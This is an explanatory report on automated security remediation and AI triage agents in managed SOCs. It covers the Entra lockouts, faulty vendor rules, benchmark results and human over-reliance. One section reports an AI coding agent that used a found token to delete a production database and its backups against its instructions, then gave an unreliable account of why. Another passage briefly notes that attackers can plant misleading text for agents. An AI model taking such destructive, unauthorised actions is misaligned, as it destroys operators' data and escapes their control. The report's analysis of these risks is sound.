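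When a user signs in, Entra issues tokens that let the user stay signed in without re-entering the password. Microsoft's systems are supposed to log only metadata about these tokens, but on Friday 18 April the company found that it had been logging the tokens themselves for a small percentage of users. Somebody with access to the logs might have misused the tokens, so Microsoft invalidated them. According to Microsoft's notice, reproduced in *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025), this "inadvertently generated alerts in Entra ID Protection". The alerts indicated that the users' credentials might be compromised. Microsoft said it had no indication of unauthorised access to the tokens.

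The blog's author, who was among those locked out, traced the event in his audit log. At 05:01 UTC, a component called MACE Credential Revocation changed the date from which his tokens counted as valid, which forced him to sign in again. The component had appeared in his organisation's account less than a minute earlier, and he had never seen it before. Microsoft describes MACE as an engine that matches credentials exposed in data breaches with their users. Judging by the log, Microsoft used a tool built for leaked credentials to cancel tokens that had not leaked, which would explain the "leaked credentials" label.

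Cancelling the tokens was reasonable and would have made most users sign in one extra time. The damage came from wrongly labelling users as at risk. An administrator quoted by Wancore, a French site that reposted BleepingComputer's first report, received an error code for a conditional access policy, a rule that sets who may sign in to an organisation's systems and under what conditions. Such a rule can block any user whom Entra considers at risk. The customer has then agreed to the block in advance and the rule works as intended, but a false label from the supplier still locks out staff.

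The scale is uncertain. Wancore quotes Reddit posts in which an administrator at a company managing other firms' IT said that about a third of its accounts had been locked, and an MDR provider said it had received more than 20,000 notifications overnight from different customers. Nobody has confirmed either figure. Microsoft's notice also seems to give the wrong date for the alerts, 20 April, while the audit log and the press reports place them on the 19th.

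Restoring one account was easy. The blog's author reset his password, which Entra accepts as proof that the risk is over. BleepingComputer's *Microsoft Entra account lockouts caused by user token logging mishap* (2025) gives Microsoft's alternative, which is for an administrator to mark the user as safe. Deciding whether to restore an account was harder. Administrators noticed that the accounts had unique passwords, a second login factor, no suspicious sign-ins, and no record in the breach-checking service Have I Been Pwned. This made a false alarm likely but did not prove it. The blog's author found nothing on Microsoft's service dashboard, and TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that Microsoft was giving customers different explanations. *Issue in Microsoft's "leaked credentials" feature triggers widespread lockouts* (2025), from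 the MDR vendor Field Effect, describes staff spending hours of the holiday weekend on false flags and account resets.

An analyst could have worked out within minutes that any one of these accounts was probably fine, but reviewing 20,000 notifications would take about 667 hours, even at two minutes each.

### One faulty rule, 400 customers

A bad rule can reach all of a provider's customers, and one from a tool's maker can reach many providers. In an early case, on 24 April 2017, the antivirus company Webroot released a rule that classified legitimate Windows files as a generic trojan, and its software quarantined them. The rule was live for only about 15 minutes but reached many managed service providers, which run other firms' general IT and often install one antivirus product for all of them. Webroot's first repair instructions suited a business fixing its own computers. The company acknowledged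 that managed service providers would need a different solution because they had to repair many customers' systems at once.

Suppose a provider has 400 customers, and a faulty rule isolates two machines at each. If checking and releasing each machine takes five minutes, all 800 take about 67 staff hours. Four analysts on a night shift would need almost 17 hours without a break, and the average machine would stay offline for more than eight hours. If each customer also phones once for ten minutes, the calls take another 67 staff hours. Meanwhile, alerts about real attacks wait in the same queue. If the same 800 mistakes were spread evenly over a year, analysts would handle about two a day, which would take about eleven minutes.

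This is correlated error, meaning mistakes that happen together because they share a cause. An average error rate cannot reveal it. Suppose each of the 400 customers has a 1 in 400 chance of a wrongful isolation on any given day, so the provider averages one affected customer a day.

- If the errors are independent, the daily number stays close to one. More than five customers would have a wrongful isolation on the same day about once in four and a half years.
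- If every error comes from a shared rule, the provider has on average 399 quiet days for each day on which all 400 customers have one.

The standard deviation, a measure of how far the daily number typically differs from its average, is about 1 in the first case and about 20 in the second. In both cases, each customer sees a wrongful isolation roughly every thirteen months. A customer can't tell from its own history, or from an accuracy figure in a brochure, whether its provider could one day have to release every customer's machines at once. Real providers fall between the two cases, because some errors, such as a misread backup schedule, affect one customer, while others, such as a faulty detection update, can affect them all.

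Automated remediation may also affect the people who repair the damage. The company that reported losing a third of its accounts in the Entra lockouts was referring to its own staff, and only assumed that its clients had the same problem. A provider that protects itself with the product it sells can lose its analysts' accounts in the same minute as its customers' machines.

Releasing every machine with one command, as Defender allows for quarantined files, would clear the queue much faster, though an analyst may still have to repeat the command for each of 400 customers. If three of the 800 machines really are infected, the command would reconnect those too. Sudden isolations across many unrelated customers are strong but not conclusive evidence of a bad rule, because an intruder who had taken over a tool that all the customers share could cause a similar pattern. An analyst would therefore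 have to check a sample before releasing the rest. Sending each new rule to a few customers first would limit how many machines a bad rule could isolate.

### What a reversal does not restore

Reversing an action on a machine usually means sending it a command or an update, which works only if the machine can still receive one. On 21 April 2010, an update from the antivirus company McAfee misidentified svchost.exe as a virus on computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3. Windows uses that file to run many of its services, including parts of its networking. Computers that lost the file also lost their network connections and restarted repeatedly. McAfee withdrew the update the same day and published a correction, but computers without a network connection could not download the correction. IT staff had to go from desk to desk and repair the machines by hand.

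Isolation software such as Expel's avoids the worst of this by keeping one connection open. But if the owner of a wrongly isolated laptop switches it off and takes it home, the laptop can't be released until it is back online. An automated action could also break the connection, for instance by removing a root certificate that the monitoring program needs to verify its server.

The staff who send the release command also need a working console. AHA's *H-ISAC TLP White Informational* (2025), a notice from the health sector's threat-sharing group that the American Hospital Association passed on, describes a Defender portal outage on 2 December 2025 that reportedly lasted more than ten hours. Many organisations could not see their security alerts during that time. The notice does not mention anyone who failed to release a machine, but a provider with no other way to release one would have had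 to wait.

Even when the command to reverse an action arrives, the work that the action interrupted may stay broken. Suppose software isolates a server that has sent 6,000 of 10,000 supplier payments to the bank. Reconnecting the server is quick, but somebody then has to find out which payments went through, because rerunning the whole job could pay 6,000 suppliers twice. This clean-up belongs in C, the cost of acting on harmless activity, even if the action is labeled reversible in the console.

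Automated remediation can permanently destroy evidence. A running program may hold some information only in memory, such as the commands an intruder has typed or the key that ransomware is using to encrypt files. Killing the program or restarting the machine usually erases this information, so investigators may never learn how an intruder got in. If the alarm was false, they may lose the evidence that would have shown that the program was harmless, and the same rule may kill it again the next day. Isolating the whole machine disrupts the business more than killing one program, but it can do less harm to the investigation because it leaves memory intact. Reinstalling the operating system, as some users did after the DigiCert alerts, can destroy even more evidence than killing a program.

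Faults in the security software can also lead to needless repairs. SC Media's *Microsoft Defender bug causing crashes resolved* reports on a later bug that crashed Defender during scans. Administrators first suspected existing infections, until they found that starting a scan caused the same crash on other devices. Microsoft fixed the bug with another update, but by then some users had again reinstalled their operating systems.

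### Agents that go beyond their task

In all these cases, software applied a rule too widely or blocked something without regard to what depended on it. An agent that chooses its own steps can also do something that nobody included in its task. The best-known recent example comes from software development. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, which held the live data its service ran on.

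TechRadar's *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities* gives a second-hand account, by an executive at the security company Mondoo, of data loss caused by an AI agent. The agent was working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes. It found an API token, a credential that lets one program give commands to another, with authority over the whole account. The agent used the token to delete the production database and several backups in nine seconds. It had explicit instructions not to take destructive actions, but these were only text that the model was supposed to follow, and the system that received the deletion command accepted the token as sufficient authority.

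Nobody could have stepped in during those nine seconds. A person could have prevented the deletion only beforehand, by keeping the token out of the agent's reach or by requiring approval outside the agent's control. Backups can't be relied on to reverse an agent's mistakes if the agent can delete them.

When asked afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed, had not verified its assumptions and had acted without authorisation. Mondoo's executive objects that this did not explain why it guessed. A more basic problem is that a language model can write a plausible account of its failure whether or not that account describes what led to the action. Investigators need a record made at the time, showing each command and the state of the system before and after it.

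Coding agents are an imperfect comparison for security operations, because a coding agent's job is to change things, often with a developer's broad permissions, while a security agent may have only a short list of possible actions. But an agent that can isolate machines and disable accounts for hundreds of customers holds powerful credentials by design. Suppose it is investigating a stolen login at one customer and finds the same foreign IP address in the records of thirty others. If its credentials cover all of them, it could lock accounts at those thirty companies, though its task concerned only the first customer. That might stop a real attack campaign, but the address might also belong to a VPN service that employees at all thirty use. Telling the agent to stay with the first customer would help most of the time, but credentials that work only for that customer would prevent the other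 lockouts even if the agent ignored the instruction.

None of the cases here is a wrongful containment by a managed provider's language-model agent, and Microsoft has not attributed any of its errors to one. The absence of such cases is only weak evidence that these agents rarely make this mistake. The providers' announcements give no error rates, and a customer whose laptop lost its connection for an hour has little reason to tell the press. Microsoft's errors became public because they affected many organisations at once and administrators discussed them on Reddit. When an agent misjudges a single customer's machine, only that customer and the provider can read the ticket.

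## How does automation let a real attack through?

A laptop's owner soon complains if software wrongly isolates it, but the customer usually never hears about a real attack that the software closes as harmless. Unless the provider samples its auto-closed cases, nobody notices the mistake until the intruder does something harder to overlook, such as encrypting files. Most of the public evidence about missed threats therefore comes from tests rather than incidents.

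An agent can let an attack through in four main ways. It may close the alert after a poor investigation, remove one file but leave the intruder's other access in place, mistake the attack for the customer's normal business, or apply one wrong verdict to later alerts.

### Closing a case because a search found nothing

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test in which an agent receives one alert, searches a working SIEM for more evidence, and then either dismisses the alert or escalates it to an analyst. The 1,247 alerts come from recordings of a four-day staged intrusion, and 225 of them belong to the attack. The researchers tested five common agent designs, all running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The simplest design made up to three searches and then answered. The others searched for longer,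 took a majority vote over three investigations, or reviewed their own answers.

Every design dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst dismissed 70.2%. The simplest design missed the fewest.

Many of the misses followed searches that returned nothing. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches found a record, but only 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong machine name or hour, but the agents often treated it as a sign that nothing else had happened.

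The habit of closing a case when the investigation finds no records is hard to spot because it is usually right. Across the five designs, these investigations led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attack alerts, so the habit was right about four times in five. In a real SOC, where attacks are much rarer, it would be right almost every time.

Tsegai and colleagues then built their own system, AIDA, which records an empty search as a gap in the evidence. AIDA dismisses an alert only if it has a positive sign that the activity was harmless or a reasonably complete search. One agent investigates and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. Using the same alerts and model as the other designs, AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0% for the other designs.

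The debate between agents may matter less than the stricter investigation. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigating agent alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, the same number as the full system. Adding the other two agents cut false alarms from five to one but meant processing more than five times as much text.

AIDA can still search for the wrong thing. In a second staged intrusion, it missed one of 20 attack alerts because it looked up a web address that the attacker had requested only once. The search returned just the original alert, and all three agents accepted that as enough.

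### The file is gone but the intruder is still signed in

Removing a malicious file is only part of a response, but automation can close the case as if the file had been the whole attack.

In this invented example, a sales manager downloads a free PDF converter at 10:02 on a Monday. The converter is really an infostealer, malware that collects passwords and other credentials. Within a minute, it copies her Microsoft 365 session token from her browser and sends it to the attacker. Anyone with that token may be able to use her account without a password or a second login factor.

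At 10:03, the EDR software recognises the program and quarantines it. By 10:05, a security agent has correctly confirmed that the file is gone, that nothing from it is still running, and that no other machine has a copy. The agent writes "malware removed" and closes the case.

At 10:30, the attacker loads the token into another browser and opens her mailbox. The EDR software detects nothing, because none of this happens on her laptop. An impossible-travel rule may not fire either, because it checks new logins and the attacker is reusing an existing session. That afternoon, a customer receives an email from her real address with new bank details for an unpaid invoice.

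In the provider's statistics, this case counts as a success, with a response in three minutes and no human effort. Requiring approval before the quarantine would not have helped, because the quarantine was correct and any competent analyst would have approved it. The mistake was that nobody proposed another necessary step, and a reviewer who sees only proposed actions can easily miss such an omission.

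The agent should have checked whether the program ran before the EDR software stopped it. If it did not run, removing the file may be enough. If it did, the provider should assume that the attacker has her credentials, end all her sessions, and have her set a new password from a clean device. On some services, changing the password does not end existing sessions. Somebody should also check for new forwarding rules and for login devices the attacker has registered.

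If an unnecessary sign-in costs $5 of her time and a delay during a real theft costs $20,000, ending her sessions is worthwhile when the probability of theft is above 5 / 20,005, or about 0.025%. A playbook could end them whenever an infostealer has run, without waiting for an agent to decide.

The same mistake can leave a second foothold, such as a remote-control program on a server or an extra administrator account. To find one, an agent has to follow the evidence from one system to another. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) tested models on 17 incident scenarios and found that OpenAI's GPT models consistently did poorly on questions that required evidence from several sources. Most of them found 64 to 69% of the reference answers, while a Llama model that an organisation can run on its own machines found 81%.

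### Attacks that look like normal business

In the in-house SOC mentioned earlier, a language model flagged nightly backups as data theft because it had no information about the backup schedule. Telling the model that large encrypted transfers at night are backups would prevent that error, but it could also let an intruder copy the customer database at two in the morning without being flagged. A safer exception would specify the backup server, destination, hours and usual transfer size, but somebody would have to update it whenever the schedule changed.

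Busy analysts often write broader exceptions than that. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research, describes how analysts facing constant false alarms resort to blanket suppression rules, which leave blind spots that skilled attackers can use.

Sometimes an alert does not contain enough information for anyone to classify it. Tsegai and colleagues looked for attack alerts whose log line was identical to a harmless one apart from the time and a process number. They found three among the 225, and AIDA missed all three. A better model reading the same line would have no more information. The researchers suggest giving agents access to account roles, approved maintenance and records of planned changes.

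Much of the knowledge analysts use to judge alerts isn't written down. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, describe junior analysts at a university SOC who decided whether to close an alert partly by rules of thumb learned on the job. An agent cannot look up these rules. Attackers can also plant misleading text in the data an agent reads, which may lead it to a wrong verdict.

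### One wrong verdict, several missed alerts

SOCs group related alerts so that analysts don't investigate the same event repeatedly. New alerts about a user may join an existing case, get a lower priority, or reach the agent along with the earlier verdict. If that verdict was wrong, grouping carries the error over to the new alerts.

In the earlier example, someone used an accountant's account from abroad at 23:40. An agent might decide that she was using a private network connection and close the alert. If someone then adds a forwarding rule to her mailbox at 23:52, an agent that hasn't seen the earlier decision might connect the rule with the foreign sign-in and escalate, but one that reads "foreign sign-in confirmed harmless" may conclude that she is tidying her email.

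An agent is more likely to miss an entire intrusion if it tends to repeat the same verdict across related alerts. Suppose an intrusion sets off five alerts and the agent has a 40% chance of missing each one, close to the lowest miss rate among the five common designs in ALERT-BENCH. If the five verdicts are independent, the chance of missing all of them is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If the last four verdicts always repeat the first, the chance is 40%. Real systems will fall somewhere between these two figures.

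ALERT-BENCH cannot measure this effect, because each investigation starts without the agent's verdicts on other alerts. It does show how poorly an agent corrects itself within one investigation. When one design reviewed its own verdicts, it corrected 16 and turned 79 correct ones into errors. It made most of these changes without new evidence. Another design corrected 25 verdicts and turned 132 correct ones into errors.

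A second agent on the same model is only a partly independent check. All five designs missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts, whereas about nine would be expected if their errors were unrelated. Running several designs would still help, since each of the other 199 attack alerts was caught by at least one. It would also create more work, since 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts were escalated by at least one design.

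Providers can limit the damage by passing on the evidence from an earlier case without its verdict, and by reopening the case when a different kind of alert arrives for the same user.

### Why accuracy misleads when attacks are rare

Suppose 10,000 alerts include 20 real attacks. A system that closes every alert is right 9,980 times, so it is 99.8% accurate, but it misses all 20 attacks.

Two other measures are more useful:

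- Recall is the share of real attacks that the system escalates: attacks escalated / all attacks.
- Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks: attacks escalated / all alerts escalated.

The table applies the error rates from ALERT-BENCH to these 10,000 alerts. Those rates may not hold here, especially the simplest design's false-alarm rate, which is based on only one false alarm in the test.

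| System | Attacks caught | Harmless alerts escalated | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes everything | 0 of 20 | 0 | 99.8% | 0% | undefined |
| Simplest agent design | 12 of 20 | about 10 | 99.8% | 60% | about 55% |
| AIDA | 19 of 20 | about 117 | 98.8% | 97% | about 14% |

AIDA catches the most attacks and has the lowest accuracy. Its precision was 94.8% in the test, where 18% of alerts were attacks, but falls to about 14% here because there are many more harmless alerts for each attack. Real attacks may be even rarer. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC, where about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a true attack. At that rate, AIDA would send analysts more than a hundred harmless alerts for each real one.

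Providers could also report the share of closed alerts that were harmless. In this example, the simplest design would close 9,978 alerts, and 99.9% of them would be harmless even though it would miss eight of the 20 attacks. A customer should therefore ask about recall and how the provider estimated it, since a provider cannot simply count the attacks it missed.

### Scores on other tests

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) tested how much a structured investigation helps. The researchers, from the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, invented an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". They paired it with two half-hour sets of logs from the same web server, one recorded during an attack and the other harmless. Four inexpensive models (GPT-5-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B) judged each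 set 100 times.

With only the alert and a short statistical summary of the logs, no model identified the attack in any of its 100 runs. In the structured workflow, the model first chose from prepared searches and could add one of its own. Separate calls to the same model then summarised the results and gave a verdict. With this workflow, each model identified the attack in 81 to 100 of its 100 runs.

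The improvement is real, but the original score of 0% correct counted "uncertain" verdicts as failures along with "benign" ones. The paper's text describes the failed verdicts as "benign", but its table shows that 264 of the 400 were "uncertain", which would normally send the case to a person. The other 136 were "benign", and the workflow reduced these to seven. GPT-5-mini identified the attack every time but also called the harmless logs uncertain every time, so it would have saved analysts no work on false alarms.

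The test was also very narrow. Each model received the same attack 100 times, which measures consistency more than breadth. The attack included repeated password guessing, and the instructions listed repeated login failures as a sign of trouble. *SherAgent* (2026) also favours structure, arguing that investigation agents given only a broad workflow fall short because they lack structured guidance.

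In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025), some of them at Microsoft, staged eight known attacks on a fictional company and gave agents 57 tables of its security logs. For each of the 589 test questions, the agent starts from one alert and must find a fact, such as the identifier of a compromised account, that it can get only by following evidence through the logs. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer that contains an intermediate finding earns part of a point, so an average score of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of answers were correct.

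Microsoft (2025) reported a top score of 0.562, for GPT-5, in October 2025. The later version of the paper reports 0.606 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.582 for GPT-5.1. Both models date from November 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the variation across attacks is still informative. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.825 on an attack involving email fraud and account takeover, and 0.491 on an intrusion in which people directed each step.

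*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tested models on 609 multiple-choice questions about malware reports and 588 about threat intelligence. An answer counted only if the model selected every correct option and no wrong one. Models available by mid-2025 correctly answered 23 to 34% of the malware questions and 43 to 53% of the threat intelligence questions. These scores are also old. *CT0* (2026) reports 17 to 26% on 478 of the malware questions, but for its own models and a base Qwen model, not for the strongest systems of 2026.

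Scores depend heavily on the task and the choice of model. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 80.51% on malware tasks of medium difficulty, while DeepSeek-Reasoner and o3-mini stayed below 50%. AIDA caught 9% of attack alerts with Llama 3.1 8B and 93% with Qwen3.5 9B, a model of similar size. A customer who knows only that a provider's agent uses a language model can therefore infer very little about how many attacks it will miss.

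### Gaps in the tests

ALERT-BENCH is the closest of these tests to a SOC's daily triage, but its attack alerts are unusually uniform. Two SIEM rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A playbook that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. Nobody could have known in advance that this playbook would work, and on another network most such errors might be harmless. But a high score on these alerts mainly shows that an agent can recognise one kind of scanning. Only two alerts came from the more dangerous stage, when the intruder gained higher permissions, and AIDA missed one.

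Unfamiliar attacks are likely to be harder for automation to catch. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) describes a detector whose alarm thresholds, set on one malware collection, let through about half of another. The detector still ranked most of the second collection as more suspicious than harmless files, so the thresholds were the problem, and fixing them would have required new samples. Wu and colleagues removed the alert tables from their database to imitate attacks that evade detection, and GPT-4o's score fell from 0.260 to 0.213. Tests that start from an alert don't cover attacks that never trigger one.

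None of these tests covers an agent serving many customers, which could misjudge activity at one company by what is normal at another. They also end at a verdict or an answer. No agent had to remove an intruder from a live system and then check that the intruder was gone, so the scores don't measure how often an agent would leave a stolen session open. Even the triage of stolen accounts is largely untested. All 433 of ALERT-BENCH's alerts about successful email logins were harmless, so an agent could have closed every one without investigating and lost no points.

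## How well do human reviewers catch the automation's mistakes?

In a trial Microsoft ran on an agent it sells, professional security analysts caught about half of the mistakes planted in the agent's verdicts. The trial covered phishing emails, not isolated machines or locked accounts, but it is still the most direct evidence on the question. Other studies mostly record what analysts believe, what they ask a chatbot, or how fast they work with help.

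### A trial with planted errors

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a software agent that judges emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Bono recruited 167 outside analysts and gave each a queue of 25 real emails. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict on every email and could open a short written explanation. The rest worked through the emails in the agent's order without knowing that software had sorted them.

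The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono had to invent its errors. Bono created wrong "not malicious" verdicts by taking a real phishing email and attaching an explanation that fitted a similar harmless one, checking that no detail obviously contradicted the email. Each queue held one phishing email with a wrong "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a wrong "malicious" verdict. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of "malicious" and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were right, so they had reason to check.

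| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts wrong, with the agent | Analysts wrong, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Not malicious (planted error) | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |
| Phishing | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 14% | 35% |

Analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict missed the phishing email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who saw no verdict.

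For wrong "malicious" verdicts, the gap was only six points and not statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts were not rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts. But each analyst saw only one such email, and by a rough calculation the true gap could be anywhere from −13 to 25 points. Even if the agent had no influence, the analysts who used it accepted more than half of its false alarms. The planted false alarms may have been unusually hard, since the control group also did worse on them than on other harmless emails. Still, the weak reviewer in the login-server example, who approved isolation for half of the false alarms, did no worse than these analysts.

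Bono's main result is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of that gain came from not reading the emails the agent had dismissed, which is how Microsoft's product normally works. Bono defends this design by arguing that analysts tend to agree with the dismissals, so having them look adds little.

Based on the trial's figures, if an agent flags 80% of phishing emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, together they catch about 70%. If the analysts also read the dismissed emails and caught 54% of the phishing among them, the total would rise to about 81%. The control group, which worked without an agent, caught 79%.

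If 12% of reported emails are malicious, as in Bono's collection, analysts would have to read about 68 dismissed emails to find each extra phishing email, which would take about two hours at 1.8 minutes per email. (The paper labels its times as seconds, but the figures for single emails add up to the totals only if they are minutes.) Two hours is worth spending to catch an email that would have led to a fraudulent payment, but not one that nobody would have clicked on.

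Real review is probably harder than the trial. The analysts in the trial worked for about 50 minutes, none of them at the end of a night shift, and the top tenth, ranked on speed and accuracy together, earned $85. One in five of the agent's "malicious" verdicts was wrong, so errors were common enough to keep the analysts looking for them. The folder also contained everything they needed to judge an email, whereas an analyst who approves the isolation of a server may need to know what the customer uses it for.

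### Experiments on speed and accuracy

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) appears to support AI assistance. The alliance, an industry association, ran the study with Dropzone AI, which sells a security agent. The association says it randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two alerts, one about access to cloud storage and one about failed logins, with or without Dropzone's product. The group with the product finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. Dropzone is a corporate member of the association and supported the project, though the association denies that Dropzone influenced the content.

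The association also advertises accuracy gains of 22% and 29%. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) reports accuracy of 97% against 86% for the first alert and 85% against 81% for the second, which are relative gains of about 13% and 5%. The larger figures may measure something narrower, because *Beyond the Hype*, the vendor Dropzone AI's page on the study, describes them as accuracy "in identifying required actions".

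The published results do not include how participants did when the AI was wrong, so they can't show whether people would have caught its mistakes. Both groups reported about the same confidence, which Virtualization Review takes as a sign that the gains did not come from over-reliance. But an analyst who accepts a wrong answer can feel just as confident as one who worked out the right answer.

Completeness scores fell by 29% from one alert to the next among participants working by hand, compared with 16% in the group with the AI. The association attributes the difference to resistance to fatigue, which is possible, but the second alert may have been harder to document without help.

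Earlier Microsoft studies leave the same gap. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) found that organisations using its Security Copilot resolved incidents about 30% faster in the third month after adoption, with no significant change in the first two. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, measured a 34.5% gain in accuracy and a 29.8% reduction in time taken, but among IT administrators. Faster resolution alone doesn't show whether a team is reviewing incidents better or reviewing them less.

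### Why reviewers stop checking

The interviews by Thurner and colleagues help explain why a capable analyst would accept a wrong verdict. The 25 practitioners came from 17 organisations and included analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. The interviews took place between January 2025 and April 2026 and lasted 79 minutes on average. Each practitioner drew an ideal workflow with a language model in it, argued against that design, and then rated the risks of invented information, bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and over-reliance, which means accepting an automated judgement without the checking the decision requires.

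Participants gave over-reliance the highest risk rating in almost all the interviews. Their greatest fear was that an analyst would trust a model that had missed an attack. "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," said the security chief who had automated the triage of impossible-travel alerts.

Participants mostly blamed people for over-reliance, and Thurner and colleagues sort their explanations into seven factors:

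- Lack of expertise: analysts who know less about a subject trust suggestions more than senior colleagues do.
- Familiarity: constant use weakens the ability to check independently.
- Normalisation: as trust grows, people drift into accepting output uncritically.
- Time pressure: a busy analyst takes the model's answer as a shortcut.
- Burnout and fatigue: a tired analyst has less energy for critical thought.
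- Presentation: a wrong answer can come with a coherent explanation.
- Shared responsibility: analysts feel less accountable for a decision that they share with an AI system.

Several of these are normal working conditions at a managed provider, where junior staff take the first look at most alerts. Some participants argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors. This view is awkward for providers, because the usual argument for these tools is that they help junior staff most.

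One SOC manager described how review might disappear without anyone deciding to drop it. People use a language model at home, find that it works, and begin to trust it at work. They skip the review once because that is easier, then again, until the model is making more of the decisions "and we are not even noticing it". Thurner and colleagues treat this as a warning about the future, but a few participants admitted that they do not always verify a model's output.

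Participants also recommended safeguards that most of them did not use. Nearly all mentioned retrieval, which supplies a model with an organisation's own documents before it answers, but only one used it. Nobody had retrained a model on their own data. Many recommended private hosting to prevent leaks, but 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud models in their SOCs. The security chief quoted above said that employees forwarded data to private email accounts to paste it into ChatGPT.

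An engineer at a managed provider said that experienced colleagues already cross-check the model's output by hand. But automated tests of that output and training against over-reliance on the model were still mostly ideas.

These are perceptions, and the researchers didn't measure how often participants missed errors. The participants had volunteered for a study about language models, most worked in Western Europe, and some may have exaggerated how carefully they check. Over-reliance also came first only among the five risks that the researchers listed. The interviews are good evidence that practitioners worry about weak review and have plausible reasons to, but they don't show how common weak review is.

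### What analysts ask when they can choose

Records of analysts' behaviour seem at first to contradict these fears. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at eSentire, an MDR provider, asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency whose researchers did the analysis, concludes that analysts preferred evidence and context that helped them make their own decisions.

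About 31% of the questions were about commands, and in these analysts typically wanted to know what a line of code found on a customer's machine would do. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, some as short as "make this better", and 11% were about scripts and other code. Most exchanges were short. Use was very uneven. One analyst asked about 600 of the questions, while 34 of the 45 analysts used the tool only lightly.

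Analysts rarely asked the model for verdicts, partly because of how it was set up. They used it through a separate browser page, it had no access to eSentire's systems, and company policy barred them from pasting in confidential data. Without the customer's logs, the model was unlikely to judge an attack well, so analysts had little reason to ask it to.

Analysts may also have received more judgement than they requested. When they asked what a command did, the model's answers often included suspicious behaviour, risks and recommended next steps, and an explanation such as "this is commonly used to steal passwords" is close to a verdict.

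The eSentire analysts decided when to ask for an opinion and what to ask about, usually with an investigation already under way. In an approval queue, by contrast, analysts see the agent's verdict on every case before they investigate, whether or not they want it. How often people choose to ask for an opinion is therefore weak evidence of how well they resist one already on the screen.

Singh and colleagues did not measure speed or accuracy, so the study can't show whether the answers led to better decisions. eSentire helped fund the work. GPT-4 was an early model, and one analyst stopped using it after two wrong answers in a row, while two others kept using it after apparent errors. CSIRO plans a follow-up with two years of data, which may show whether the questions changed as the models improved.

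Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, found similar caution in 892 Reddit posts about security work from December 2022 to September 2025. Posters mostly described language models as decision support, and rarely as having full control over a response. They used general-purpose models mainly for tasks whose results they could easily verify, and they limited the tools' autonomy partly because checking the output was a burden. The researchers could not confirm the posters' jobs.

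### Automation bias and lost skill

Other industries faced this problem before security did. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how language models rely on security tools, also summarises the research on how people rely on automation. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated judgement over one's own checking. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, for instance by approving the isolation of a healthy server (an error of commission), or to overlook a problem because the software did not flag it (an error of omission).

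Nobody proposed ending the sales manager's stolen session, which is an example of omission. Bono's trial did not test whether analysts notice missing steps, because they only had to give a verdict on each email.

People can also trust software too little. Researchers call this disuse, and false alarms often cause it. An analyst who has rejected ten bad proposals in a row may reject the eleventh without reading it, even though it would have stopped an attack.

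The argument about lost skill comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whose paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) dealt with industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave those operators to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Operators who seldom run the process by hand lose the ability to do it well, yet they have to take over in unusual conditions that demand more skill than normal. Bainbridge also cited vigilance studies in which even motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened.

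Unlike a control room operator, a reviewer working through an alert queue has to make a decision every few minutes. But if nearly every decision is "approve", the work may become just as monotonous, and Bainbridge's point about practice applies. An analyst who has spent two years approving finished investigations has had little practice at conducting one.

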